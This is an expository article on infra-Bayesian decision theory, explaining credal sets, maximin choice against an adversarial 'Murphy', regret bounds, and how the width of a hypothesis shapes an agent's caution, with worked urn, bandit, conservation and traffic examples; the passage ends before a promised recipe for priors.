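# How the choice of hypotheses sets an infra-Bayesian agent's pessimism

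## What an infra-Bayesian agent believes, and why it is called too pessimistic

Infra-Bayesianism is a mathematical theory of how an agent can learn and make decisions in a world too complex for it to describe completely. An ordinary Bayesian agent assigns a probability to every possible course of events. An infra-Bayesian agent may leave parts of the world without probabilities, and it judges each plan by the worst outcome those parts could produce. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, who posts as Diffractor, introduced the theory in a 2020 forum post, *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*. They combined sets of probabilities, an idea from the older field of imprecise probability, with the theory of reinforcement learning, which studies agents that learn by acting and collecting rewards.

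Critics object most to the agent's assumption that the worst will happen. The agent's degree of caution under this assumption depends on the hypotheses the designer supplies, and the dispute is over whether well-chosen hypotheses can keep that caution reasonable.

### Why an agent cannot count on a true hypothesis

A Bayesian learner starts with a prior, a probability distribution over hypotheses that each describe the environment completely. Realizability is the assumption that one of these hypotheses is exactly true. If it holds, and the prior gives the true hypothesis a probability above zero, a theorem of Blackwell and Dubins guarantees that the predictions of an agent that follows one policy will converge to the true probabilities. Without realizability, there is no such general guarantee.

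Brittany Gelb (2025), in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, shows the difference with coin flips. An agent assumes that the flips are independent, that the coin has a fixed bias, and that all biases are equally likely. After $h$ heads in $n$ flips, it gives the next head a probability of $(h+1)/(n+2)$. If the flips are independent and the bias is fixed, this probability converges to the true bias. If heads and tails strictly alternate, the agent has the mechanism wrong, but its probability settles near 1/2, which is the best its hypotheses allow. Now suppose the sequence runs one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on, with each run twice as long as the last. The agent gives heads a probability of about 2/3 at the end of each long run of heads, just before tails begin, and about 1/3 at the end of each long run of tails, just before heads begin. The probability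 keeps swinging between these values however much data the agent sees.

The designer can't simply add hypotheses until the truth is among them. The agent has to compute with its hypotheses, so each must take less computation to run than the agent itself. The physical world takes more, because it contains the agent, the hardware it runs on, and other agents that may be more powerful. Kosoy said on Daniel Filan's podcast AXRP in 2021 that Bayesian agents hold "a dogmatic belief that the world has low computational complexity". They are certain of this false belief because all their hypotheses take little computation.

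The difficulty also arises between equals. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) describes Alice and Bob, who play a known game and each assume that the other's strategy comes from some class. The strategy that does well against everything in the class may not belong to the class. If Alice's strategy belongs to it, then Bob's does not, and none of Alice's hypotheses describes him. Finding a general and natural class that avoids this remains an open problem.

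A reader of Gelb's post pointed out a gap in the argument from computational limits. An agent can sometimes learn which hypothesis is true without being able to run it. Suppose an unknown function labels every graph either with the size of its largest clique (a set of points all joined to one another) or with the size of its largest independent set (a set of points with no joins between them). Both are intractable to compute in general, but the agent can tell which function it is with a single query. For a graph of $n$ points with every pair joined, the first function gives $n$ and the second gives 1. Another participant conceded the point but called such cases contrived, and said it seems extremely implausible that a class people can specify in practice, and an agent can feasibly learn, would also contain an exact description of the universe. That answer is convincing for an agent acting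 in the physical world. In a game or a simulation, an exact model may be small enough that realizability is a fair assumption.

### Credal sets

An agent that cannot describe its whole world may still be able to describe part of it. The theory needs a way to express this partial knowledge without inventing probabilities for the rest.

Suppose an urn holds 100 balls, red and black, in an unknown proportion. A Bayesian with no other information would usually call the two colors equally likely. Another observer might assign no probability at all, allowing that the chance of red could be anything from 0 to 1 and considering no value more likely than another. This is called Knightian uncertainty, after the economist Frank Knight, who wrote about unmeasurable uncertainty in 1921. It differs from saying "one half" with low confidence, which still gives the observer a number for pricing bets.

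Suppose the observer then learns that the urn holds at most 25 red balls. The chance of red now lies between 0 and 1/4, but the observer still has no idea where in that interval it falls. The interval is an example of a credal set, a nonempty, closed and convex set of probability distributions. Closed means the set includes its boundary, so a worst member exists. Convex means any mixture of two members is also a member. If an observer thinks two distributions are possible and has no view on which is likelier, a coin toss between them should count as possible too.

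Requiring credal sets to be convex loses some information. An agent may know that there are either at most 25 red balls or at least 75, but a convex set that contains a 1/4 chance and a 3/4 chance of drawing red must also contain their mixtures, such as a 1/2 chance, so the smallest credal set that covers both cases also covers the gap between them. This doesn't change the decisions of an agent that looks only at worst cases, because the expected reward under a mixture is never lower than under the worse of the two distributions being mixed.

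That worst case has a simple formula. For a credal set $\Psi$ and a reward $f$ that depends on the outcome, Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, define the expectation as

$$\mathbb{E}_{\Psi}[f] := \min_{\mu \in \Psi} \mathbb{E}_{\mu}[f].$$

A ticket that pays 1 if the ball is black has a worst-case expectation of 3/4 when the urn holds at most 25 red balls. If the urn's composition is unknown, the worst-case expectation is 0, since every ball might be red.

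### Laws, Murphy and the maximin rule

An agent's hypotheses have to connect its actions with outcomes. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis, called a law, assigns a credal set over outcomes to each action or, over longer stretches, to each policy (a plan of what to do after every possible history). Appel and Kosoy give the example of a robot that cooks and cleans among people. Fixed probabilities describe the robot's movements and the objects it handles fairly well, but only a set of distributions can describe the people, who may also react in hard-to-predict ways to what the robot did yesterday. A law for this robot would be nearly exact about a cup on the edge of a table and very loose about the person standing next to it. A law's width is how much it leaves open.

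A law is true if the environment always draws its outcomes from some distribution that the law allows. Several laws can be true at once. For example, an urn with 10 red balls satisfies "at most 25 red", "at most 50 red", and the empty law, which allows anything. So the agent's hypotheses need to include a true law that is informative enough to act on, but not an exact description of the world.

Given a law, the agent follows the maximin rule: it chooses the policy whose worst-case expected reward is highest. Write $h$ for the law, $x$ for an action, $y$ for an outcome and $r$ for the reward. The guaranteed value of the law is then

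$$V_h := \max_{x}\; \min_{P \in h(x)} \mathbb{E}_{y \sim P}[r(x,y)].$$

The literature uses the name Murphy for whatever picks the worst distribution. Murphy knows the agent's policy and can choose differently in every round based on what has happened so far, but only from what the law allows. Murphy is a device for proving lower bounds, and Diffractor and Vanessa remark that an agent that faces no real adversary will do better than its guarantee. Some sources use losses instead of rewards, which makes the worst case a maximum and the rule minimax but changes nothing of substance.

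Gelb gives an example in which the rule is useful. There are two yes-no questions, each equally likely to have the answer yes or no. Omega, a very good predictor who also knows the answers, picks one to ask. The player may bet on yes, bet on no, or decline. A correct bet wins \$1.10 and a wrong one loses \$1. Bob is a Bayesian who assumes that his choice of bet doesn't influence which question he gets. By his own probabilities he is right at least half the time, so he expects to gain at least five cents a round, and he bets. But if the two answers are independent, Bob's planned answers are both correct only a quarter of the time. In the other three quarters Omega can ask a question he will get wrong, so his real expectation is $\tfrac14(1.10) - \tfrac34(1) = -0.475$, a loss of about 48 cents a round.

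Ingrid is infra-Bayesian. Her law fixes the probabilities of the answers but leaves Omega's choice of question open. For every way of betting, her credal set contains a distribution under which the expected payoff is negative. Declining pays zero under every distribution in the set, so she declines.

Ingrid's caution can also cost her money. If Omega in fact picked the question by tossing a fair coin, betting would earn her five cents a round on average, but she would refuse to bet as long as this was her only law.

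### Where probabilities enter

Usually it is not her only law. An infra-Bayesian agent has uncertainty at several levels and treats them differently. Inside each distribution in a credal set there are ordinary probabilities, such as the even odds on Omega's answers. Across the members of one credal set there are none. Then, above the laws, there is usually a prior, which gives each law $h_i$ a weight $w_i$. In the AXRP interview Kosoy describes the resulting value of a policy as an average of minimums. If $h_i(\pi)$ is the credal set that law $h_i$ gives for policy $\pi$, and $R$ is the total reward, the value is

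$$\sum_i w_i \min_{P \in h_i(\pi)} \mathbb{E}_P[R].$$

Suppose an agent holds a probabilistic mixture of laws, with weight 0.8 on "at most 25 red" and 0.2 on the empty law. The ticket on black is then worth $0.8 \times 0.75 + 0.2 \times 0 = 0.6$, because Murphy can do what he likes within each law but cannot move weight from the first to the second. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built a small working agent of this kind. They use both this mixture and a Knightian mixture, which pools the laws without weights and values the ticket under the worst of them, so the same ticket is worth nothing.

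A prior over laws can serve its purpose as long as some informative law in it is true, whereas a Bayesian prior over complete descriptions of the world goes wrong if the exact truth is missing from it. An agent that cannot assign probabilities to complete descriptions may therefore still be entitled to assign them to laws, without retreating to the Bayesian position.

If the agent updates each distribution in a credal set separately by Bayes' rule after an observation, it may then choose something under the maximin rule other than the plan that looked best beforehand. To prevent this, the full theory attaches to each distribution a scale factor and a constant that represents the reward at stake in the events that did not happen. An agent that fixes its entire policy in advance needs only the credal sets.

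### Regret and learnability

The weights in a prior describe only the agent's initial beliefs. The defense of the theory rests mainly on what the agent can learn, and therefore on how its reward compares with that of an agent that knew the law from the start.

Regret measures the shortfall. Suppose the agent follows policy $\pi$ for $T$ rounds, and let $\theta \models h$ mean that environment $\theta$ obeys law $h$. In Appel and Kosoy's definition, with the notation adapted,

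$$\mathrm{Reg}(\pi,h,T) := \max_{\theta \models h}\left( T\,V_h - \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(x_t,y_t)\right]\right).$$

The benchmark for an infra-Bayesian agent is an agent that knows the law but not what Murphy will choose. This is more lenient than the benchmark in much of learning theory, which compares the learner with the best action for the actual environment, or with the best fixed action in hindsight.

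A hypothesis class $H$ is learnable if there is one family of policies $\pi_T$, a policy for each horizon, whose average regret vanishes under every law in the class:

$$\lim_{T \to \infty} \frac{1}{T}\,\mathrm{Reg}(\pi_T,h,T) = 0 \quad \text{for every } h \in H.$$

The policy may depend on the horizon but not on which law is true, so the agent has to find that out by acting. (Some papers use a discount factor approaching 1 instead of a growing number of rounds.) Such classes include Kosoy and Pathak's linear problems.

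The whole defense depends on a consequence that Appel and Kosoy point out. If an agent has low regret under every law in its class, its average reward will be close to or above the highest value that any true law in the class guarantees. In the example of the urn with 10 red balls, suppose the agent bets on the color of each of many draws, with the ball put back each time. Its class contains "at most 25 red", "at most 25 black" and the empty law, of which the first and last are true. The empty law guarantees nothing, but including it does not weaken the agent's guarantee, because low regret under "at most 25 red" already requires an average reward of nearly 3/4. An agent that always bet on black would average 0.9, but the guarantee stops at 3/4 because no law in the class limits the number of red balls to 10.

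### The complaint and the reply

The complaint about pessimism came from a reader of the 2020 post. The reader wrote that in the worst case a person dies of a stroke in the next few seconds, yet nobody picks policies by how they would do in that case. The reader thought a worst-case guarantee might be reassuring, but found it more suspect to choose policies by the worst case, which can be arbitrarily far from the average. The reader also expected the reply that an agent without a complete prior has no average case to use, and thought it insufficient because, if there are possibilities outside the agent's class of hypotheses, the agent does not have the real worst case either.

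Another forum participant made a milder version of the point, arguing that leaving things to chance brings some good luck as well as bad, so a sensible person assumes Murphy is bound by laws that nobody has discovered yet and perhaps nobody will.

Kosoy replied to the first reader that an infra-Bayesian agent assumes the worst only of what is "not only unknown but unknowable". The agent has a prior over many laws, one of which can put an upper limit on the probability of a stroke in the next few seconds. The agent would learn that law and plan accordingly. She also defended the lack of an average case. To average over complete descriptions of the world, she argued, a realistic agent must assume that the world is both simple and easy to compute, which is false. Under her alternative, the agent assumes only that the world has some simple and easily computed properties that it can exploit.

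The urn example supports the main part of this claim, since an agent with a suitable class does not behave as if every ball were red merely because one of its laws permits it. But "unknowable" here means whatever the agent cannot pin down with the laws in its class, including things that a better class would have let it learn. Someone who drew from the urn for an afternoon could learn that red comes up about one time in ten, yet under the guarantee, Murphy can still choose any rate below one in four.

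The stroke is also a harder case than the urn. An agent can watch a thousand draws, but it cannot estimate its own risk of a fatal stroke from repeated experience. A law that limits the risk must either carry enough weight in the prior from the start or tie the risk to something the agent can safely observe, such as what happens to other people. Either way, a designer has to put that law in the class, and it has to be true. Kosoy's reply is therefore a claim about which laws designers can write, and it needs to be tested as one. A tight limit on the risk may be false, and a limit loose enough to avoid that problem may leave Murphy most of the freedom that the reader complained about.

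## How the width of a hypothesis changes the agent's choice

Widening a law makes it more likely to be true, but also gives Murphy more to choose from. It is easy to prove that this weakens the agent's guarantee. The effect on the agent's behavior is harder to predict, since the same widening can stop an agent from betting in one problem and lead it to gamble in another.

### A wider law never guarantees more

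Suppose law $h'$ is wider than law $h$, so that for every action $x$ the credal set $h'(x)$ contains $h(x)$. Murphy can still pick anything he could pick before, so the worst case of each action either falls or stays where it was:

$$\min_{P \in h'(x)} \mathbb{E}_P[r] \;\le\; \min_{P \in h(x)} \mathbb{E}_P[r] \quad \text{for every } x.$$

The guaranteed value is the highest of these worst cases. If none of them rises, the highest can't rise either, so $V_{h'} \le V_h$. In the urn example, loosening "at most 25 red" to "at most 50 red" lowers the value of a ticket on black from 3/4 to 1/2.

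Narrowing a law raises the agent's guarantee only if it removes the worst cases of the agent's best options. Suppose the observer knew that the urn held at most 25 red balls and now learns that it also holds at least 10. The ticket on black is still worth 3/4, because its worst case is still 25 red balls, while a ticket on red goes up from 0 to 1/10. Murphy's choice depends on the agent's action. *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (2018) has an example in which the chance of heads lies between 0.28 and 0.7. A ticket paying 1 on heads is then worth 0.28 and a ticket paying 1 on tails is worth 0.3, although one of the two must pay.

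An agent can assign an action a low guaranteed value without expecting the worst. As the statistician Bickel recounts, the economist Daniel Ellsberg distinguished pessimism, an excessive belief that the worst will happen, from conservatism, which only means acting as if it will. The maximin rule requires conservatism. An agent that values the ticket on black at 3/4 need not believe that 25 of the balls are red. Its choice depends only on how the values of its actions compare, so a wider law can lower all of them without changing its behavior.

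### A law with adjustable width

Robust statistics has a standard construction that sets the width with a single number. Peter Huber proposed it in 1964, according to *Identifying Heterogeneous Decision Rules From Choices When Menus Are Unobserved* (2024). The designer gives weight $1-e$ to a trusted distribution $P$ and weight $e$ to a distribution $Q$ that could be anything at all:

$$\Psi_e = \{(1-e)P + eQ \;:\; Q \text{ any distribution}\}.$$

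At $e=0$ only $P$ is left, at $e=1$ everything is possible, and each increase in $e$ produces a set that contains the previous one. The expected payoff under a member of the set is $(1-e)\,\mathbb{E}_P[f] + e\,\mathbb{E}_Q[f]$. Murphy controls only the second term, and he makes it as low as possible by putting all of $Q$ on the worst outcome. The worst-case value is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}_{\Psi_e}[f] = (1-e)\,\mathbb{E}_P[f] + e \min f.$$

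*Upper Expected Meeting Times for Interdependent Stochastic Agents* (2025) uses this kind of mixture to make conservative estimates for a system whose controls may not work as intended. It interprets $e$ as the degree of unreliability.

Take a bet that wins 1 with probability 0.6 and loses 1 otherwise. Under $P$ it is worth 0.2. Under the wider law it is worth

$$(1-e)(0.2) + e(-1) = 0.2 - 1.2e.$$

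Declining pays 0 for certain, so the agent accepts only if $e$ is below 1/6. At $e = 0.1$ the bet is worth 0.08, and at $e = 0.25$ it is worth $-0.1$. Under the law, the chance of winning can be as low as $0.6(1-e)$, which equals one half at $e = 1/6$. For larger $e$, the law includes coins on which the bet loses money on average.

An agent that can choose its stake bets the maximum whenever $e$ is below the threshold of 1/6 and nothing when $e$ is above it, because doubling the stake doubles the bet's value. Above the threshold, the agent also refuses the other side of this even-money bet, which is worth $-0.2 - 0.8e$. No probability of winning would make a Bayesian expect to lose on both sides.

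The width a bet can bear depends heavily on its worst outcome. If the bet is worth $m > 0$ under $P$ and its worst payoff is a loss of $L$, the agent accepts when

$$e < \frac{m}{m+L}.$$

Adding a third outcome, with a loss of 100 and zero probability under $P$, leaves the bet worth 0.2 under $P$ but lowers the threshold for $e$ from 1 in 6 to 1 in 501. If the possible loss has no limit, the agent refuses at every $e$ above zero. The complaint about the stroke applies fully to a law like this one, since a disaster with zero probability under the trusted model can decide the choice. The designer can prevent this only by restricting what the weight $e$ covers.

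### Which actions the ambiguity affects

The disaster deters the agent because declining avoids it. Suppose instead that the agent must play one of two slot machines, which pay 1 with probabilities 0.6 and 0.5 under the trusted model. The weight $e$ now covers anything, including a power cut that stops both machines. The worst payoff is 0 on either machine, so their values are $0.6(1-e)$ and $0.5(1-e)$. Both shrink by the same factor, so the agent picks the better machine whenever $e<1$. At $e=1$ both values are 0, so the law ranks the machines equally. If the agent could also leave with a sure 0.2, it would do so once $e$ exceeded 2/3.

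Something similar happens over many steps. In a Markov decision process, the standard model of sequential choice, the agent moves among states, and its action determines the reward and the chances of each next state. A discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 makes a reward $t$ steps away count for $\gamma^t$ of its size. *Policy Gradient in Robust MDPs with Global Convergence Guarantee* (2022) analyzes the adjustable set in this setting. Restated in rewards, the worst-case value of state $s$ is

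$$v(s) = \max_a\Big[r(s,a) + \gamma(1-e)\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')\Big] + \gamma e \min_{s'} v(s').$$

The last term is the same for every action, because Murphy can send the agent to the worst state whatever the agent does. That leaves an ordinary decision problem with the smaller discount factor $\gamma(1-e)$. With $\gamma = 0.95$ and $e = 0.1$, this factor is 0.855. A reward of 2 that is ten steps away counts for about 1.20 under the old factor and 0.42 under the new one, so under the wider law the agent takes a reward of 1 now instead of waiting. *Distributionally Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Strong Duality* (2024) also finds that this kind of robustness amounts to a shorter effective horizon.

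*Policy Gradient in Robust MDPs* treats the result as a sign that these sets have limited uses. That seems right for a designer who wants a careful agent. The wider law makes the agent impatient but gives it no new reason to take precautions, because no precaution reduces what Murphy can do next. To get precautions, the designer has to write a law that gives Murphy fewer options after some actions than after others.

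The more ambiguous action may be the familiar one. Suppose a trader can sell to a regular buyer, who has paid seven times in ten, or stake the goods on a well-tested coin that pays the same price half the time. If the trader gives weight $e$ to the possibility that the buyer's record is no guide, then under the maximin rule the sale is worth $0.7(1-e)$ of the price and the toss is worth 0.5. The trader therefore gambles once $e$ exceeds 2/7. The rule values known odds at their average and marks down only unknown ones, so a wider law about the familiar option can favor the bolder one.

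Ellsberg's best-known problem, whose payoffs Bickel sets out, shows that a designer can't judge this from the law alone. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. A ticket paying \$100 on red has a worst-case value of \$33.33, and the same ticket on black has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent chooses red. Now suppose both tickets also pay \$100 on yellow. The worst-case value of "red or yellow" is still \$33.33, but that of "black or yellow" is \$66.67, because exactly 60 balls are black or yellow. The agent switches to "black or yellow", although the law is the same and both tickets gained the same prize. A Bayesian's choice would not change, because the added prize raises both expectations equally.

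### The interval-bandit experiment

Aryal and colleagues tested their agent on a bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among arms, like the levers of slot machines, that pay at unknown rates. This problem has two arms, each paying either 1 or 0. An unknown mechanism, possibly an adversary, sets new payment probabilities at every step. The agent knows only that arm 1's probability $p_1$ is between 0.3 and 0.7 and arm 2's probability $p_2$ is between 0.4 and 0.8.

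The worst point of this region is $(0.3, 0.4)$. Arm 1 guarantees 0.3 a step and arm 2 guarantees 0.4, so the agent always pulls arm 2. Mixing the arms at random would lower the guarantee toward 0.3.

Aryal and colleagues compare agents by regret in its ordinary sense, the shortfall from the arm that is actually better. The largest shortfalls occur at the corners of the region:

| $(p_1, p_2)$ | Better arm | Shortfall per step from pulling arm 1 | Shortfall per step from pulling arm 2 |
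|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, 0.4) | 2 | 0.1 | 0 |
| (0.3, 0.8) | 2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| (0.7, 0.4) | 1 | 0 | 0.3 |
| (0.7, 0.8) | 2 | 0.1 | 0 |

Pulling arm 1 can therefore add up to 0.5 to expected regret at each step, and pulling arm 2 up to 0.3. Over a thousand steps, the maximums are 500 and 300. The simulation shows one run of each agent in its own worst configuration, and the infra-Bayesian agent had the lower regret, as these totals suggest. Appel and Kosoy instead define regret relative to the guaranteed value of the law. By that definition, always pulling arm 2 has no regret.

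The result is weaker evidence against Bayesian agents than it may seem, because the Bayesian agents in the comparison had priors that put all their probability on one corner of the region. Arm 1 is the better choice at only one of the four corners, $(0.7, 0.4)$, so the poor Bayesian result comes from an agent that was certain of that point. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with a uniform prior over the region also picks arm 2. The ambiguity doesn't affect the infra-Bayesian agent's choice either, because the two intervals are equally wide and the worst case for each arm is 0.2 below its midpoint (0.5 for arm 1 and 0.6 for arm 2). If arm 2's interval had run from 0.25 to 0.95, with the same midpoint, its worst case would have fallen below arm 1's worst case of 0.3. The infra-Bayesian agent would then have switched to arm 1, while the agent with the uniform prior would have stayed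 with arm 2. The experiment does show that an agent can act on the intervals directly, without first inventing a prior.

The choice of arm 2 also depends on the decision rule. *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* describes a stricter test, under which an agent prefers one action to another only if the worst-case expected difference between their payoffs is positive. Arm 2 fails this test because it can pay 0.3 less than arm 1, and arm 1 fails it too. An agent that wanted to minimize its largest shortfall from the better arm would choose at random, pulling arm 1 with probability 3/8. Its shortfall would then average at most 0.1875 a step, provided the mechanism had no advance access to the random draw.

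### Why the agent never switches

Suppose that arm 1 in fact pays with probability 0.7 at every step and arm 2 with probability 0.4. The agent's law is true, its guarantee holds, and it gives up 0.3 a step for as long as it plays. Seeing arm 1 pay well would not change its mind. Aryal and colleagues defend this as correct behavior under Knightian uncertainty, because an adversary could make arm 1 look attractive and then cut its payments once the agent chose it. The law allows exactly that, since the probabilities can change at every step and no run of payments limits what comes next. As this is the agent's only law, it has no hypothesis under which arm 1's record would count as evidence. (In the same paper's trap bandit, where the agent has ordinary probabilities for the arms' rates, it can learn.)

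Fixing the probabilities would not by itself change the agent's choice. Suppose the law required both rates to stay constant but let them lie anywhere in the same region. The point $(0.3, 0.4)$ would still be possible, and there each pull of arm 1 earns 0.1 less on average than a pull of arm 2. Always pulling arm 2 earns an average of at least 0.4 a step everywhere in the region, so it remains the maximin policy. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, gives the general result for box-shaped sets, in which Murphy can choose the probabilities for each state and action independently of all the others. For such sets, fixed and changing probabilities give the same guaranteed value, and one policy that ignores the past is optimal against both.

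Sets of other shapes can make a worst-case agent learn. In an example of Grand-Clément's, one of two actions always leads to a good state, which gives a reward of 1, and the other always leads to a bad state, which gives none. After each visit the agent returns to the start and chooses again. Murphy decides at the outset which action is the good one and can't change it later. A policy that ignores the past does best by tossing a coin every time, which gets half the possible reward. A policy that tosses the coin only once, then keeps to whichever action turned out to be good, loses at most the first reward. With a discount factor of 0.9, the worst-case return is 2.37 for the first policy and 4.29 for the second, out of a possible 4.74. Exploring helps here because, under this law, if one action is bad, the other must be good.

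A designer could write a similar law for the interval bandit, in which one arm pays with probability 0.7 on every pull and the other with probability 0.4, but which arm is better is left unspecified. Both possibilities lie inside the original region, so this law is narrower. Always pulling arm 2 would still guarantee only 0.4, but an agent that tried both arms and then kept to the better one would average close to 0.7 over a long enough run. This higher guarantee holds only if the rates are constant and have those values. A designer who isn't sure of that can keep the wide law and add narrower ones beside it, so that the agent can learn which to rely on.

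## Writing hypotheses that constrain what is modelled and leave the rest open

A designer who adds a narrower law has to decide what the law will constrain and what it will leave to Murphy. One of Appel and Kosoy's examples is a self-driving car. The designer can predict part of what other cars will do from physics and common driving habits, but the rest depends on the quirks of individual drivers. Unfamiliar objects also come into sensor range, with probabilities that change between days and places. A law for the car could constrain the predictable part and leave the quirks and the new objects open. Appel and Kosoy think that in rich environments such a partial description may be much easier to write and to learn than a full one.

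### A credal set for each action

An infra-bandit is a law whose credal set depends only on the agent's current action, so Murphy chooses from the same credal set every time the agent takes a given action. If $A$ is the set of actions and $\Box O$ is the collection of all credal sets over the outcomes $O$, an infra-bandit is a function $h: A \to \Box O$. The interval bandit is an example.

*Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* has an example with two actions, $a$ and $b$. Here is a version with three outcomes (0, 1 and 2) and some numbers filled in. After $a$, outcome 2 has a probability between 0.1 and 0.3. After $b$, outcomes 1 and 2 are equally likely. Nothing else limits Murphy. Suppose outcome 2 has a loss of 10 and the other outcomes have a loss of 0. After $a$, Murphy can raise the probability of outcome 2 to 0.3, for an expected loss of 3. After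 $b$, he can rule out outcome 0 and give outcome 2 a probability of 1/2, for an expected loss of 5. The agent should choose $a$ because its worst-case expected loss is lower.

If outcome 1 is the bad one, Murphy can give it a probability of 0.9 after $a$ but only 1/2 after $b$, so the agent should choose $b$. The law is the same whichever outcome is bad, so a designer needs some idea of which outcomes matter before deciding which probabilities to limit.

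Because Murphy knows how the agent learns, he can cause smaller losses in early rounds, let the agent draw the wrong lesson, and cause larger losses later. A learning agent's guarantee has to cover this kind of deception too.

### Hidden states

In an infra-POMDP, unlike an infra-bandit, last year's events can limit what may happen this year. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a Markov decision process whose states the agent can't see directly. An infra-POMDP replaces the POMDP's exact probabilities for the next state with a credal set. It has a set of states $S$, a credal set of distributions over the starting state, a transition rule $T: S \times A \to \Box S$, and a map $B: S \to O$ from states to observations. When the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, Murphy picks a distribution from $T(s,a)$, the next state $s'$ is drawn from it, and the agent observes only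 $B(s')$.

The forum post *crisp supra decision processes*, which uses the prefix "supra" because it works with losses, gives an example in which the agent can see the state. Each year, a conservation group either works to prevent poaching of a local tiger population, leaving a 0.06 chance of extinction, or does nothing. If it does nothing, the chance of extinction depends on how well connected the core groups of tigers are. The conservationists' best estimate is 0.2 at 25% connectivity and 0.08 at 50%. Connectivity is hard to measure and changes with factors such as prey supply, so the law allows any chance between 0.08 and 0.2.

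Under this law, if the group does nothing for ten years, the tigers survive with probability at least $0.8^{10} \approx 0.11$. If it prevents poaching every year, the probability is $0.94^{10} \approx 0.54$.

Suppose ecologists also find that poor connectivity never lasts two years in a row. The group still can't observe connectivity, but the designer can make it a hidden state. If the group does nothing, the transitions are:

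| Hidden state this year | Chance of extinction | Hidden state next year if the tigers survive |
|---|---|---|
| Poor connectivity | 0.2 | Good connectivity |
| Good connectivity | 0.08 | Either, as Murphy chooses |

Murphy can still decide whether the first year is poor and whether a poor year follows a good one. The worst he can do is start with a poor year and then alternate, which leaves a survival probability of $0.8^5 \times 0.92^5 \approx 0.22$. The constraint has doubled the survival probability guaranteed by doing nothing, even though the group never sees what it constrains.

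The current state determines Murphy's options, but his choice among them can depend on the whole history. *Crisp supra decision processes* proves that any law generated by a set of environments has an equivalent infra-POMDP. But the proof builds each state from a complete environment and the history so far, so the resulting infra-POMDP can be as hard to compute with as an exact description of the world. The designer of a practical agent therefore has to find a law that needs few states. For example, three states are enough to fix every even bit of a sequence and leave the odd bits free.

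### Equations on average outcomes

An agent with thousands of possible actions can't learn a separate credal set for each. In the robust linear bandits of Kosoy and Pathak, a few equations define all the credal sets at once. The action $x$ and the outcome $y$ are both lists of numbers. A law consists of two matrices, $B$ and $C$, and a vector $d$. After action $x$, it allows every distribution whose mean outcome $\bar y$ satisfies

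$$C\bar y + Bx + d = 0.$$

These laws are still infra-bandits and have no memory, but the same few numbers cover infinitely many actions. If the equations determine the mean completely, Murphy can only change how outcomes scatter around it. If there are fewer independent equations than measurements, he can usually also move the mean in the directions the equations leave free.

*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) applies a more general version of this form to setting a city's traffic lights. Two roads leave a residential neighborhood, one to the beach and one to the cinema, and a third road crosses both. The expected traffic on the crossing road is constant, and so is the expected total of beach and cinema trips. The split between beach and cinema depends on the weather, the films showing and the lights themselves, since drivers know the settings in advance. Drivers may even switch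 abruptly from one destination to the other when a light's setting passes some threshold.

Suppose the totals are 600 leisure trips and 400 trips on the crossing road. With $y$ listing beach, cinema and crossing trips, the law is

$$\bar y_{\text{beach}} + \bar y_{\text{cinema}} = 600, \qquad \bar y_{\text{crossing}} = 400.$$

Two equations for three quantities leave Murphy one free choice, the split. Now compare two settings of the lights, each with a two-minute cycle. In the equal setting, every light is red for one minute. In the other, the beach road has red for half a minute and the cinema road for a minute and a half, and the crossing road has red whenever the road it meets has green. Kosoy's model ignores queues, so a driver's average wait is the chance of meeting a red light times half its length. The expected total waits, in minutes, are:

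| Setting | All leisure trips to the beach | All leisure trips to the cinema |
|---|---|---|
| Equal lights | 350 | 350 |
| Lights that favor the beach road | 287.5 | 587.5 |

With equal lights, Murphy's choice has no effect. The law allows anything from an empty beach to an empty cinema, yet it guarantees the same total as a law that specifies the exact split. But the agent passes up the 287.5 minutes it could have on days when everyone goes to the beach.

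Kosoy also suggests how to turn a model like this into a hypothesis class. Unknowns that stay roughly constant over time become parameters that distinguish one law from another, and unknowns that change unpredictably go into the credal sets. The traffic example has one law for each pair of totals. The agent can learn the totals from experience, but the laws leave the split open however long it watches.

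The agent needs to observe more than its reward for this to work well. If the reward is the only measurement, a linear equation either fixes its mean or leaves it free. An inequality such as "the mean is at least 0.4" would allow a range, but Kosoy found that classes built this way are often hard to learn. The agent can instead record powers of the reward as extra measurements. For a reward between 0 and 1, requiring the average square to be 0.25 allows any mean from 0.25 to 0.5. The mean is 0.25 if the agent receives 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise, and 0.5 if it always receives 0.5.

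### Coarsening an exact model

A designer who has an exact model that is too large to use can derive a law from it. Coarsening, as *crisp supra decision processes* describes it, merges states whose differences the agent will ignore. Let $c$ be the map that takes each detailed state to its merged state. For a merged state $s$ and action $a$, the new transition rule is

$$\tilde T(s,a) = c_*\Big(\overline{\mathrm{ch}}\,\{T(s',a) : c(s')=s\}\Big).$$

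The designer collects the next-state distributions of every detailed state merged into $s$, adds all their mixtures and the limits of those mixtures ($\overline{\mathrm{ch}}$), and then keeps only the probabilities of the merged states ($c_*$).

The exact environment satisfies the resulting coarse law by construction, so the agent's class can contain a true law without containing the exact environment. If a policy has a guaranteed reward under the coarse law, it earns at least that much in the exact environment, provided that the merged states have the same reward or the designer uses the lowest of their rewards.

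Merging can also lose information the agent could have used. Suppose poor and good years for the tigers alternate, starting with a poor one. Merging the two kinds of year into a single state, "tigers alive", gives the original interval from 0.08 to 0.2. If the group does nothing, the true probability of survival over ten years is about 0.22, but the coarse law guarantees only 0.11 because it allows Murphy to make every year a poor one.

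### A recipe for a prior over tractable laws

A forum participant asked Kosoy what justifies a probability distribution over the laws in the agent's class if the truth lies outside that class. Kosoy replied that the class probably contains an informative law that is a coarsening of the truth, and suggested a way to imagine building the prior.

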